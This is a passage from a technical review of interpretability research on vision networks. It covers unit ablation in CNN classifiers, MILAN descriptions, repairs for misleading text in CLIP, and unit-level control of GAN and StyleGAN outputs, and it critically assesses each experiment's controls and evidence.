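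Bau and colleagues ran this experiment in 2020 on VGG-16, the scene classifier with the airplane unit. They switched off each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, one at a time and without retraining. Each time, they measured how well the network could still tell each kind of scene from all the others, using balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They used the results on the training photographs to rank the units by importance for each scene, then removed whole groups of units and measured the effect on separate photographs.

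The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off just those four lowered the classifier's accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the results for larger groups.

| Units removed | Ski resorts against the rest | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
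| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network needs about 20 of the 512 units to recognise ski resorts, but hardly needs them to recognise other scenes. The pattern holds across all 365 scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced average accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

The 20 units also matter for scenes other than ski resorts. Only one test picture in 365 shows a ski resort, so getting all of them wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. It fell by 0.7 points, so accuracy on other scenes must have fallen too.

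*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a single unit barely changes a network's overall accuracy but significantly reduces its accuracy on some classes. Morcos and colleagues measured overall error, which would show little of this effect.

The ski resort experiment is a weaker test of descriptions than it looks, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by importance and read the labels afterwards. Snow and mountains clearly belong at a ski resort, but a reader could probably also have found a reason for "sky", "person" or "fence". A stricter test would use the labels to predict which units matter for ski resorts before removing any. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) similarly picks the five most important features for each class, then marks each one as core or spurious. Choosing by importance is a sensible way to find problems, because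 nobody spends time on units that don't matter, but it doesn't test whether the labels can predict which units do.

### Sorting units by the wording of their descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues worked in the other direction. They had MILAN, their captioner trained on human descriptions, describe the units of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They scored each unit on one property of its description, removed the units in order of that score, 2% at a time, and tracked the network's accuracy. They did this for seven properties:

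- the number of nouns, verbs, adjectives or prepositions
- the length of the description
- the depth of its grammatical structure
- the largest difference in meaning between any two of its words

The researchers removed units in random order five times as a baseline. Accuracy fell faster than the baseline when they removed units whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions, and more slowly when they removed units whose descriptions combined very different words, as in "dog faces and cupcakes". They conclude that units for attributes and relations are relatively important to the network, and that units combining dissimilar things are less important.

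The units' position in the network could explain much of this. Adjectives are most common in descriptions of early layers, while mixtures of dissimilar words are most common in descriptions of late ones. The early layers are also much smaller, with 64 units compared with 512 in the last group. One step removes about 20 units, almost a third of a 64-unit layer but only 4% of a 512-unit layer. The random orders don't correct for this, because they spread the removals over the whole network. A better baseline would remove random units but match the number removed from each layer.

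A more persuasive example from the same experiment is a late unit whose MILAN description mentioned both animals and vehicles. The unit strongly influenced the scores for "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When Hernandez and colleagues pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the result as an amphibian. This is only one hand-picked unit, but such a specific and strange mistake was predictable from its description and weights.

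### Counting face units

The search for face units, the audit example mentioned earlier, didn't involve switching any units off. It found 142 face-selective units in 12 networks trained on images with blurred faces, about 12 per network, and 213 in networks of the same designs trained on ordinary ImageNet, about 18 per network. Hernandez and colleagues used only unblurred pictures for the inspection by hand.

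A search for words such as "face" misses face units that MILAN described as "people" or "animals", so both counts are minimums. MILAN also learned only from units in networks trained on unblurred pictures, so it may miss more face units in networks trained on blurred ones. If it does, the real difference is smaller than the difference between the counts. The 142 confirmed units are still enough to show the main finding, that blurring doesn't stop networks from developing face detectors. It would take an ablation experiment to show whether the classifiers use these units.

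### Repairing a classifier that reads the label

In their last experiment, Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 10 ImageNet classes with 1,000 pictures each. Half of the pictures had the correct class name written in the top-left corner, so the network could learn to use the text instead of the object. The 1,000 test pictures each had a random class name, which was usually wrong. The network classified 58.8% of these correctly, compared with 69.9% of pictures without misleading text.

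To repair it, the researchers

1. had MILAN describe 1,024 units, and kept the 300 whose descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter";
2. switched off each of these text units on its own and measured how much accuracy fell on validation pictures, which were made in the same way as the training pictures;
3. removed the text units one after another, starting with those that the network could most easily do without.

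With 13 units removed, accuracy on the misleading pictures was 4.9 points higher, at 63.7%. That closes a little under half of the gap.

However, Hernandez and colleagues arrived at the number 13 by measuring accuracy on the misleading pictures, which an engineer who doesn't yet know how the text will mislead the network wouldn't have. They also tried a rule that uses only the validation pictures and stops removing units just before accuracy on those pictures falls and doesn't recover. This rule removes 8 units and gains 3.1 points, which is the fairer estimate of what the method can do in practice. The gain is 31 more correct answers on a test of 1,000 pictures, and it comes from a single trained network, so another training run could easily give a noticeably different result.

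### How much of the gain comes from the descriptions?

Removing units that a network doesn't need can improve its accuracy, as Bau and colleagues saw for single scenes, so Hernandez and colleagues checked whether the ranking alone could have produced the gain. They ranked all 1,024 units in the same way and removed them in order, ignoring the descriptions. Accuracy rose by less than 1 point, so the descriptions must have contributed something to the original gain.

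It is harder to tell how much the descriptions help. If the text units are spread evenly through the full ranking, only about 4 of the first 13 units removed in this control are text units. Removing 13 text units would mean removing about 44 units in total, including 31 that are not text units. The control shows that the 300 text units are a better place to look for units to remove than the network as a whole. It doesn't show that the 300 descriptions are right, because the repair used only 13 of them and many of the other 287 could be wrong.

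The ranking may even have made the repair less effective. Half of the validation pictures have the correct name written on them, so a unit that helps the network read the name looks important and is placed late in the order for switching off. The procedure therefore probably leaves on the units that contribute most to reading, which may be one reason why more than half of the gap remained.

The paper does not report two more controls that would help separate the contributions. Removing the text units in random order would show what the ranking adds. Ranking 300 random units from the same mix of layers would show whether any smaller group would have done as well.

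Even a perfect repair wouldn't prove that a unit's description is accurate. Suppose a unit responds to any sharp black-and-white marks in the top-left corner. Its exemplar set would be full of written names, MILAN would probably call it a text unit, and removing it would help the classifier. A description can therefore be good enough for choosing which units to remove without being accurate.

### Later repairs, with and without descriptions

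In the more recent paper *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer and colleagues also look for unwanted units by meaning, comparing each unit's vector with phrases for valid and misleading signs. They use a separate score to estimate how much each unit contributes to each prediction, so an auditor can concentrate on the misleading units that the network relies on. In one test, they check a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, against the ABCDE rule, a checklist doctors use to judge moles.

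*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes 4,096 directions in the last four layers of a CLIP image network, using the network's weights instead of exemplar sets. A language model, GPT-5-mini, rates from 1 to 5 how closely each description relates to background or location. The method then switches off every direction rated 3 or higher, to stop the network from classifying birds by the scenery behind them. Because the choice doesn't depend on an importance ranking, this tests the descriptions more cleanly than MILAN's repair does, provided that removing the same number of other directions doesn't help as much.

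Other methods choose which units to switch off without using descriptions. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) divides the training pictures into those with a misleading cue and those without, and switches off the SAE features that are clearly more active on the pictures with the cue. *NeuronTune* (2025) doesn't require pictures to be labelled for the cue. It identifies biased units from their patterns of activation, suppresses them and retrains the rest of the model. Descriptions are still useful for finding a cue that nobody has thought to collect pictures of, but once such pictures exist, measuring the units directly is the more obvious approach.

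This kind of repair depends on the network keeping the unwanted cue in separate units. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) ranked units by how little they respond to the background. Restricting a ResNet-50 classifier to the top 50 units improved its results on the group of pictures where it had been weakest. The same approach failed with DINOv2, probably because its units mix object and background, so switching one off removes some of both.

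Misleading text has attracted the most work, because CLIP also reads words in pictures and can mistake a cat with "Goose" written on it for a goose. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) repair this by switching off attention heads, the parts of a transformer that gather information from different patches of a picture. They wrote text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and ranked the heads by the share of their attention that fell on the text. They then went down the ranking, switched off each head whose removal improved accuracy on misleading pictures, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point.

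Removing these heads from five versions of CLIP raised accuracy on ImageNet pictures with misleading text by 17 to 22 points and lowered it on ordinary ones by less than 1 point. It also worked on collections of real photographs that were not used to choose the heads. The gains are much larger than MILAN's, although the networks and tests are too different for a direct comparison. Hufe and colleagues also turned the heads' attention to the picture up and down. The stronger this attention was, the more the text misled CLIP, which is good evidence that CLIP uses these heads for reading.

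In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) object that attention alone doesn't show what a head encodes. They split each head's output into sparse features and look at the pictures that activate each feature. If the pictures look unrelated but all contain writing, the feature probably concerns text. Their method uses something like an exemplar set, but replaces the description with two scores. They report improvements of up to 46.9%, with at most a 1% loss on ordinary pictures.

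A repair for misleading text can succeed without involving units for text. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) uses a few units that produce abnormally large activations at certain positions in a picture. A search of the descriptions for "text" would probably have missed these units. A text-recognition program finds the writing, and the method moves the large activations onto it, which hides the text from the rest of the network. Misleading text fooled the original CLIP in 50.5% of cases. Blanking out the text in the picture reduced this to 7.6%, and the method worked about as well by changing about 0.02% of the network's units.

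*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studies a network that reconstructs images and identifies 36 units that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy noise. Restoring these units' activations to their values for a clean image did not improve the reconstruction, which suggests that the units don't cause the damage that speckle does. "Speckle" would accurately describe what activates them, but an engineer who relied on that description to repair the network would have changed the wrong units.

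## Can switching GAN units on or off add or remove a chosen object?

Switching units on or off can add or remove some objects in some places. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues switched off 20 of the 512 units in one layer of a generator, which removed most of the people, curtains and windows from its pictures of conference rooms. The same treatment only shrank or thinned out the tables and chairs. Switching units on added doors to churches, but no door appeared when they tried this in the sky.

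The generators are Progressive GANs, which first learn to make very small pictures and gain layers for finer detail during training. Each generator makes one kind of scene, such as churches or living rooms. The researchers label each unit by where in the picture it is active, then switch it on or off to find out what it causes.

### Labelling units by what appears in the picture

The labels come from IoU, as in Network Dissection. Because nobody has outlined the objects in generated pictures, a segmentation network does this by assigning object names to pixels. It recognises 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Bau and colleagues also split each object into top, bottom, left and right halves to find units that specialise in part of an object.

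They also replace Network Dissection's fixed 0.5% cut-off. Each pairing of a unit and a concept gets the threshold t that maximises

I(mask, concept) / H(mask, concept)

The mask is the region where the unit's enlarged feature map exceeds t. I is the mutual information between the mask and the concept's region, and H is their joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. The ratio I/H is 0 if the two regions are independent and 1 if each fully determines the other. A unit for a large object can therefore have a large mask. This probably helps explain the high IoUs of the best units, such as 0.34 for a table unit in a dining-room generator and 0.29 for a sofa unit in a living-room generator.

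Units that match objects are most common in the middle of the network. In the living-room generator, the first convolutional layer has almost none, while layers 4 to 7 have many. From layer 10 on, units mostly match materials, edges and colours. Most of the interventions therefore use layer 4.

To check the labels for all 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator, the researchers asked five to nine people per unit to look at its most activating pictures and describe the highlighted regions in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the answers used the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of these units a label with an IoU above 0.05. The label matched the people's word for 104 units, and most of the others were close, such as "ottoman" where people wrote "sofa". Other raters judged 149 (96%) of the 154 automatic labels accurate.

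That percentage leaves out 47 units that people could name but the method could not confidently label. One of them responds to white stripes along the top and bottom of a picture, a pattern the segmentation network has no label for. If these 47 are counted, the method accurately labeled 74% of the units that people could name. The check does not measure the accuracy of labels for the other 311 units.

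The automatic label may be the better one in the five cases that raters rejected. People called one unit "sofa" after seeing its top 20 pictures, but across the 1,000 pictures the method used, the unit was mostly active on ceilings.

### Measuring what the units cause

A unit can match trees without helping to draw them, for example if it only shares inputs with the units that do. Bau and colleagues therefore combine the results of insertion and ablation into one number, the average causal effect (ACE):

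ACE = (E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]) / E[s(x)]

Here x is the normal picture, x_on is the picture with the units forced to a high constant k, and x_off is the picture with them set to zero. The function s is the share of pixels that the segmentation network assigns to the object, and E is the average over many latent codes and positions. Dividing by the normal share makes rare and common objects comparable.

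Suppose trees normally cover 20% of the pixels, but 30% when the units are on and 5% when they are off. The ACE is (0.30 − 0.05)/0.20 = 1.25. Insertion contributes 0.5 of this and ablation 0.75. A set of units with 45% on and 20% off would also have an ACE of 1.25, even though switching it off removes no trees. Anyone who wants to delete an object therefore needs the ablation result separately. The researchers report the share of the object's pixels that disappeared in their removal experiments.

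Each unit has its own constant k, which is the unit's average activation at positions where the generator draws the object, with more weight on positions that the object covers more fully.

### Searching for a set of units

Objects tend to depend on several units, so the researchers need to find a set that works together. A layer of 512 units has about 4 × 10³⁵ possible sets of 20, far too many to try. They replace the choice between on and off with a number α between 0 and 1 for each unit, which sets the strength of the intervention. If r is the unit's normal activation, then

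- partial ablation changes it to (1 − α)r;
- partial insertion changes it to αk + (1 − α)r.

With r = 4, k = 10 and α = 0.5, partial ablation gives 2 and partial insertion gives 7. At α = 0 the unit keeps its normal activation, and at α = 1 the intervention is complete. Because α can change gradually, gradient descent can search for the values that minimise

−ACE(α) + λ‖α‖

where ‖α‖ is the length of the vector of all 512 values and λ sets how much the search favours small interventions. Without this penalty, the search could simply turn up every unit in the layer, which would produce the object but reveal nothing about which units matter. The researchers then keep the 20 units with the highest α.

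The labels still influence this search, because each unit's α starts at its IoU for the object divided by the highest IoU of any unit. For trees, the best-matching unit starts at 1, and a unit with half its IoU starts at 0.5. The search also concentrates on useful positions, half of which already contain the object and half of which would contain it if all 512 units were set to k.

### Correlated units compared with causal units

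Bau and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing units by switching off larger and larger sets of tree units in a church generator. The units chosen by the causal search removed more of the trees than those with the highest IoU. This is expected, since the search optimises that effect directly. The comparison covers only one object in one generator.

Units chosen by IoU, which measures only correlation, can still have a large effect. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues skipped the causal search and picked the 20 units in layer 4 of a church generator that best matched trees. Switching them off removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The painting program mentioned earlier also picks its 20 units per object by IoU.

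An object can also appear when the unit that matches it is inactive. Unit 314 in the kitchen generator predicts large windows reasonably well. Predicting a large window whenever the unit's highest activation exceeds 8.03 is correct 78.2% of the time. But the generator also makes some pictures with large windows without activating this unit, so other units can probably produce windows too. If so, switching off unit 314 alone would not reliably remove them.

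### Which objects disappear

Objects are easier to remove from some scenes than from others. Bau and colleagues switched off 20 window units in generators for five kinds of scene. Most windows disappeared from the conference rooms, but bedroom windows were as hard to remove as conference tables. In some scenes the windows only became smaller or fewer, or turned into similar-looking objects such as paintings.

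The researchers suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene requires it. Chairs are practically part of the definition of a conference room, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows, so almost every bedroom in the training photographs would have had a window.

A simpler explanation is that 20 units are too few for some objects. The researchers switched off 20 units each time to compare objects and generators on equal terms, but some objects have more matching units than others. Layer 4 of the living-room generator has 65 sofa units, and layer 3 of the dining-room generator has 31 units for tables or parts of tables. If the conference-room generator has a similar number of table units, switching off 20 would leave many others active. Switching off larger sets would help to separate the two explanations. If tables still appeared with every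 table unit off, the idea that they are not optional would be more convincing.

When trees disappear from a church picture, walls and windows appear in their place. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator had already computed the parts of the building that the trees were hiding. But the later layers could also have filled the gap to match the surrounding wall, as a photo editor fills the space left by a deleted object. Comparing the remaining activations at a tree's location with those at an exposed wall might show whether the generator had already computed the wall behind the tree.

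### Why a door appears on a wall but not in the sky

To insert doors, Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units on at a single position in layer 4 of a church generator. The feature maps in this layer are 8 by 8, so one position corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square in the finished picture. The same intervention produced doors that varied in size, style, angle and colour to suit the building. Sometimes it only enlarged an existing door, which also counts as adding door pixels.

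At most positions, no door appeared. Adding a door worked best where the building already had a window, and it also worked on brick. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues tried every position in 10,000 pictures, this time with door units chosen by IoU, and found it nearly impossible to add a door to trees or sky.

The researchers describe this as a veto by the later layers. To trace it, they inserted doors at various positions and measured how much every later layer changed, relative to each channel's usual activation. The small change in layer 4 grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. In layer 14, close to the finished picture, the effect was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. In *On the Units of GANs* (2019), a short account of the same work, Bau, Zhu and colleagues say they still don't know how the later layers suppress the door.

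It could happen in at least two ways. Suppose a later filter draws door frames when its weighted total is positive, and the door units contribute 3 to that total.

| Possible cause | Total on a wall | Total in the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Sky units suppress the door | 3 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| The door needs support from building units | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

In the top row, the 4 comes from sky units with negative weights, so the sky units veto the door. In the bottom row, it is a constant that the door units can't overcome without help from wall units. Either mechanism would stop a door from appearing in the sky. Switching off the sky units while inserting the door could distinguish the two mechanisms, because a door should then appear only if the sky units had been suppressing it.

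Bau and colleagues note that forcing all 512 units at a position to their door values tends to produce a door. If that is also true in the sky, the 492 units that the insertion leaves unchanged must help prevent a door from appearing there. This would fit either explanation, since those units include the active sky units and the inactive building units.

During training, the generator would hardly ever have combined door activations with sky activations, so its later layers would not have learned what to draw. The absence of a door therefore doesn't prove that the generator has learned a rule against doors in the sky. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2018) raises the related concern that interventions in general can take a generator outside the range of pictures it learned to make. A large forced value can also push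 later units to their limits and spoil the picture.

### Switching off units that cause visible faults

Bau and colleagues also used ablation to remove artifacts, the distorted or unnatural patches that GANs sometimes produce. A person looked at the ten pictures that most activated each unit in layer 4 and picked the 20 units whose pictures had the most obvious faults, which took about ten minutes.

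Switching off the 20 artifact units lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. FID compares the averages and spread of the features that an image classifier computes for generated and real pictures, so a lower score means that the two sets are more alike. Raters judged the repaired picture more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when random units were switched off.

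The control shows that the choice of units matters. But the 10,000 generated pictures in the test all strongly activated the artifact units, so the average picture from this generator would probably improve much less. *On the Units of GANs* reports different figures for what appears to be the same test, with a fall in FID from 52.87 to 32.11 and a preference of 79.0%. The FID drops by a little under 40% in both versions.

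The researchers also automated the search. For each unit, they generated 200,000 pictures, kept the 10,000 that activated it most, and calculated their FID. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 had also been chosen by hand.

In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, a different group (Tousi, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) tested this automatic version on three Progressive GANs. They labelled 1,000 faulty pictures from each generator and regenerated them with the suspect units switched off. They also tried their own method, which trains a classifier to recognise faulty pictures, marks the regions the classifier relies on, and picks the units whose activity has the highest IoU with those regions. The table gives the FID of each set of pictures.

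| Treatment | Churches | Bedrooms | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty pictures, unchanged | 46.95 | 61.17 | 36.16 |
| Random units off | 53.43 | 67.46 | 42.10 |
| Automatic choice by FID | 40.66 | 48.48 | 44.37 |
| Choice by overlap with faults | 32.82 | 44.93 | 35.40 |
| The same, weakened across several layers | 23.96 | 40.71 | 34.71 |
| Normal pictures, unchanged | 22.37 | 29.15 | 29.80 |

Using FID to choose which units to switch off improved pictures of churches and bedrooms but made faces worse than switching off random units did. One reason may be that FID measures how far a set of pictures differs from the whole training collection, so a unit for something realistic but uncommon can also score badly. Tousi and colleagues found such a unit in the church generator. Its pictures looked natural, but it had the fifth-worst FID of 512 units.

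Their own method did better on all three generators, especially when it weakened the worst 20% of units in each of the early layers instead of switching off 20 units in one layer. Even so, people judged only about half of the corrected pictures normal. The correction sometimes removed a person's glasses along with a fault in the background. Removing more units shrank a stain in one church picture, but it also degraded the trees and the building.

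Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, look for artifact units without any labels. They noticed that activity in faulty regions is often fragile, meaning that it drops quickly when the latent code changes slightly, while units that draw normal parts of a picture stay active over a wider range of changes. Weakening the fragile units raised a measure of realism on all four StyleGAN2 generators they tried, although the gain for horses was tiny. On the older Progressive GANs, it improved faces but made churches and bedrooms worse, the reverse of what happened when Tousi and colleagues chose units by FID. Artifact units exist in several generators, but neither automatic method finds a set that is safe to remove in all of them.

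### Do the effects hold in other GANs?

Other researchers have also controlled parts of a picture by changing a GAN's internal activations, but mostly with different interventions, so their results don't exactly replicate the object experiments. Besserve and colleagues grouped channels by which part of the picture they affect, without using labels. They then replaced each group's activations with those from another generated picture, rather than with a constant. In DCGAN and BEGAN, this transferred hair or facial features from one face to another. In a BigGAN trained on ImageNet, it could put a teddy bear in a tree.

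Besserve and colleagues had to intervene on two successive layers of BEGAN to get a noticeable change, and two layers also worked better than one in BigGAN. They think this is because BEGAN has more layers than their simpler generators. In BigGAN, some information also bypasses the layers in each block, and each block receives the latent code and the class directly, so the network could partly undo a change made in a single layer. They argue that groups of units are a more meaningful level of description than single units, which fits the need for sets of 20 units in the Progressive GANs.

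Single channels are more useful in StyleGAN2. This generator computes one number per channel, called a style parameter, that controls how strongly the channel varies across the whole picture. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) found in *StyleSpace Analysis* that 1,871 of the 6,048 style parameters for feature maps in a face generator consistently affect one region, such as the hair or the mouth. They found 421 such parameters in a bedroom generator and 913 in a car generator. Of four that affect the ear in the face generator, one controls whether an earring is present. These controls are precise, but many adjust an existing part of the picture, which may be easier than adding a whole object at a chosen place.

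The choice of layer also matters for newer methods. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) adds a small network to a trained GAN that lets users edit named concepts. Its interventions reached a steerability of 47.3% near the middle of the generator but only 27.1% close to the output, where a change has less influence on the picture. This fits the earlier finding that object units are most common in the middle layers.

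Measuring the effects is harder in a poor generator, because the labels and the ACE both depend on the segmentation network, which can mislabel distorted pictures. In an older GAN trained on bedrooms, Bau and colleagues found units with labels such as "sky" and "building". Most of these labels disappeared when they excluded units with a high FID. If an intervention damages the picture, the segmentation network might likewise miss an object that is still there or detect one that isn't.

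Some objects may have no units to switch on. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) describes a later study in which Bau and colleagues found that bedroom and church generators leave out some things, including people and fences, instead of drawing them badly. If a generator never draws fences, there are no fence pixels for a unit to match and no typical activation to use as k.

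## Can a written description pick out the GAN units that control an image?

There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers choose GAN units by a free-text description, force them on and check whether the thing described appears, although a paper on another subject could include such a test. The available evidence is indirect. Units that match a word from a fixed list can often add or remove the object it names. Text can also pick out useful controls if a program compares it with what each control does to the picture. Neither result shows that a phrase written about a unit's exemplar set would identify units that control the image.

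### MILAN's descriptions of BigGAN

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to describe 8,736 BigGAN units, but only to compare its descriptions with human ones. All three applications in the paper use classifiers, and the appendices add detail about those experiments but include none that switch on GAN units. Hernandez's 2022 MIT thesis, which has the same title, lists the same three applications in its abstract.

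The MILAN paper justifies working from exemplar sets partly by citing Bau and colleagues, who used highly activated regions to find units that make a generator draw an object. But to remove trees, Bau and colleagues ranked all the units in a layer by their IoU with trees and took the top 20, and MILAN's descriptions don't provide a ranking. MILAN uses only 202 different words to describe the BigGAN units, so each word appears about 90 times on average. Someone looking for 20 units to draw buildings could easily find several times that many with "building" in their description, and would have no way to choose among them.

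The wording also leaves unclear what should appear in the image. For one BigGAN unit, the human annotators wrote "top of a building or bus", "bus ceilings" and "variations of bus and train aisles". All three may fit the highlighted regions, but they predict different images. Another unit got "fruit, insects, food" from a person and "food" from MILAN. If forcing that unit on produced a beetle, only the person's description would have been right, even though BERTScore probably rates the two as similar.

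The human descriptions suggest where to look for different kinds of control. In the BigGAN trained on ImageNet, adjectives make up 7.8% of the words describing first-layer units and 22.8% of those describing last-layer units. This fits the finding in *GAN Dissection* that units near the output mostly match materials, edges and colours. Units for adding objects are therefore probably in the earlier layers, and units for changing colours in the later ones.

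### Finding single channels in StyleGAN2

Wu and colleagues come closer to testing whether a written description can pick out units, because they choose StyleGAN2 channels for a named attribute and then change them. StyleGAN2 turns its random input, z, into a list of 512 numbers, w, and then turns w into the style parameters, s. The style parameters act on the whole picture, so a user can't choose where the change happens, unlike when inserting a door.

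Wu and colleagues first checked whether it makes sense to name single style parameters. They generated 500,000 faces, scored them with classifiers for attributes such as smiling and grey hair, and trained models to predict the attributes from the numbers in z, w or s. Disentanglement measures the extent to which each number relates to only one attribute, and completeness measures the extent to which each attribute depends on only one number.

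| Numbers used | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| z | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| w | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| s | 0.75 | 0.87 |

They then found channels in two ways. One way is to measure which part of the picture each channel affects. For a given face, the program calculates how strongly each point in the picture would respond to a small change in the channel, and keeps the most responsive points as a mask. A segmentation network outlines the hair, mouth and other regions. The channel's score for a region is

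overlap = |mask ∩ region| / |region|²

Each mask has the same size as the region it is compared with. The score is the number of region points the mask covers divided by the square of the region's size, which gives more weight to small regions. If a channel's masks cover 100 of 200 points of hair and 5 of 10 points of mouth, the scores are 0.0025 and 0.05, so the channel counts as a mouth channel on that face. A channel is assigned a region only if that region scores highest on most of 1,000 faces and does so at least twice as often as the runner-up.

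This produced the 1,871 local channels in the face generator, but a label such as "ear" can correctly identify where a channel acts without describing how the ear would change. Wu and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring channels in nine regions and judged for themselves whether each made a meaningful change. Their counts add up to 37 of 45 for the top five channels per region, 62 of 90 for the top ten and 103 of 180 for the top twenty. The rate also varied a lot by region. They judged 19 of the top twenty eyebrow channels meaningful, but only 6 of the top twenty ear channels.

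The other way starts from example pictures of an attribute, and resembles selection by description more closely. The program takes the style parameters of each example and expresses them as distances from the generator's average, in standard deviations. It then ranks each channel u by

θ(u) = |μ(u)| / σ(u)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those distances over the examples. Suppose one channel is on average 2 standard deviations above normal in pictures of grey-haired people, with a spread of 0.5, and another is 3 above normal with a spread of 3. The first has a θ of 4 and the second a θ of 1, so the first is the better candidate. The ranking depends only on which values go with grey hair. Nobody has changed a channel yet.

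Wu and colleagues tried this for 26 facial attributes with 1,000 examples each, and checked the 30 highest-ranked channels by changing them and looking at the result. For 16 attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute on its own, and for 14 of those the top-ranked channel did. Picking the top-ranked channel would therefore have worked for 14 of the 26 attributes, or 54%. Most of the other ten attributes, such as "young" and "chubby", combine several changes, so the generator may have no single channel for them.

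This is encouraging evidence that units associated with a feature can be used to control it. But it comes from one generator of centred faces, and changing an existing face may be easier than adding an object to a scene. The researchers also judged the results themselves.

In a further test on sideburns, smiles and grey hair, 20 examples were enough to get a working channel into the top five more than 92% of the time, provided that the search covered only channels for the relevant part of the face. A program could get those examples from a written description by using CLIP to find 20 generated faces that match "grey hair", and then rank the channels by their activations. This would still differ from reading descriptions of the channels, because the text would describe only the wanted attribute.

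### Comparing text with what a channel does

*StyleCLIP* (Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) presents three ways to edit StyleGAN images with text. One of them, called global directions, selects style channels by how the image moves in CLIP's joint image-text embedding when each channel changes. None of the three methods uses written descriptions of the channels.

For each channel c, the method generates pairs of pictures that differ only in that channel, one with a higher value (x⁺) and one with a lower value (x⁻). The channel's effect is the average difference between their CLIP vectors:

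Δi(c) = average of I(x⁺) − I(x⁻)

The requested edit is also a difference, between a target text t such as "grey hair" and a neutral text t₀ such as "hair":

Δt = average of T(p, t) − T(p, t₀)

Here I and T are CLIP's vectors for pictures and text, and the average runs over several sentence templates p. The method assumes that a successful edit moves the picture's vector in the same direction as the text's. The relevance of channel c is therefore the average projection of its effect onto that direction,

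R(c) = Δi(c) · Δt / |Δt|

and the method ignores every channel whose relevance is below a threshold β. The remaining channels form the edit.

In a simplified two-dimensional case, let Δt point along the first axis and let β be 0.1. The numbers are invented.

| What the channel does | Δi(c) | R(c) | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| turns hair grey | (0.30, 0.05) | 0.30 | yes |
| turns hair grey and adds wrinkles | (0.20, 0.30) | 0.20 | yes |
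| changes the background | (0.02, 0.40) | 0.02 | no |

The second channel passes although most of its effect is unrelated to hair colour. Raising β to 0.25 would remove it, but a higher threshold can also remove channels needed for the edit.

*Robust Text-driven Image Editing Method that Adaptively Explores Directions in Latent Spaces* (2023) lists as a limitation that the user has to supply a neutral text as well as the target text. It also says that, according to StyleCLIP's developers, global directions gave the most disentangled edits of their three methods.

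SemanticLens also stores one vector per unit and compares it with text, as StyleCLIP does with the channel vectors Δi(c). But SemanticLens uses pictures in which the unit was active, while StyleCLIP uses the change that the channel causes, so a phrase chosen to fit Δi(c) would be an output-based description. A researcher could compute both kinds of vector for the same channels and check whether they rank the channels in the same order for a phrase such as "grey hair". If the orders were unrelated, descriptions based on top pictures would be a poor way to find controls, at least as measured by CLIP.

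*StyleMC* (2021) also uses CLIP to measure effects, but it searches for one change to many style channels at once instead of scoring each channel separately. The change is chosen to bring a batch of 128 random pictures closer to the text, with a penalty for changing the person's identity. The same change works on other pictures. Text can therefore guide the search for a combination of channels that works, but the program still has to test changes to the channels to find it.

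### Naming directions instead of units

Another approach is to name directions, each of which combines many of the generator's numbers. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (2021), Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues moved a generator's pictures along candidate directions and asked people to describe in their own words what changed. They split the descriptions into single words and found a direction for each. They report that the words still describe the changes for new kinds of picture and new observers, and that users can combine the words.

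This is good evidence that free text can reliably name a control. But the annotators saw the effect of each direction before naming it, whereas MILAN's annotators saw only where a unit was active. We can therefore infer little from this result about whether MILAN's descriptions also reliably name controls.

*CLIP2StyleGAN* (2021) finds the main directions in which a large set of pictures varies in CLIP's image space, labels them using CLIP's text encoder, and only then maps them to edits in StyleGAN. This is closer to the missing test, because a label chosen before the edit could turn out not to match it. However, the labels belong to directions in CLIP, and mapping those directions to StyleGAN is a separate step that could introduce errors.

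A description of a GAN unit could also come from a different network. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid et al., 2023) matched units in classifiers with units in GANs by finding pairs that are active in the same places on the same generated pictures. To move or enlarge an object in a picture, the method shifts or enlarges the activity of the matched units, then searches for a latent code that reproduces the changed activity. If a match is good, a description of the classifier's unit should also fit the GAN's unit. But the description would still only describe when the unit is active, and the edits don't test whether it predicts what the GAN would draw if that one unit were forced on.

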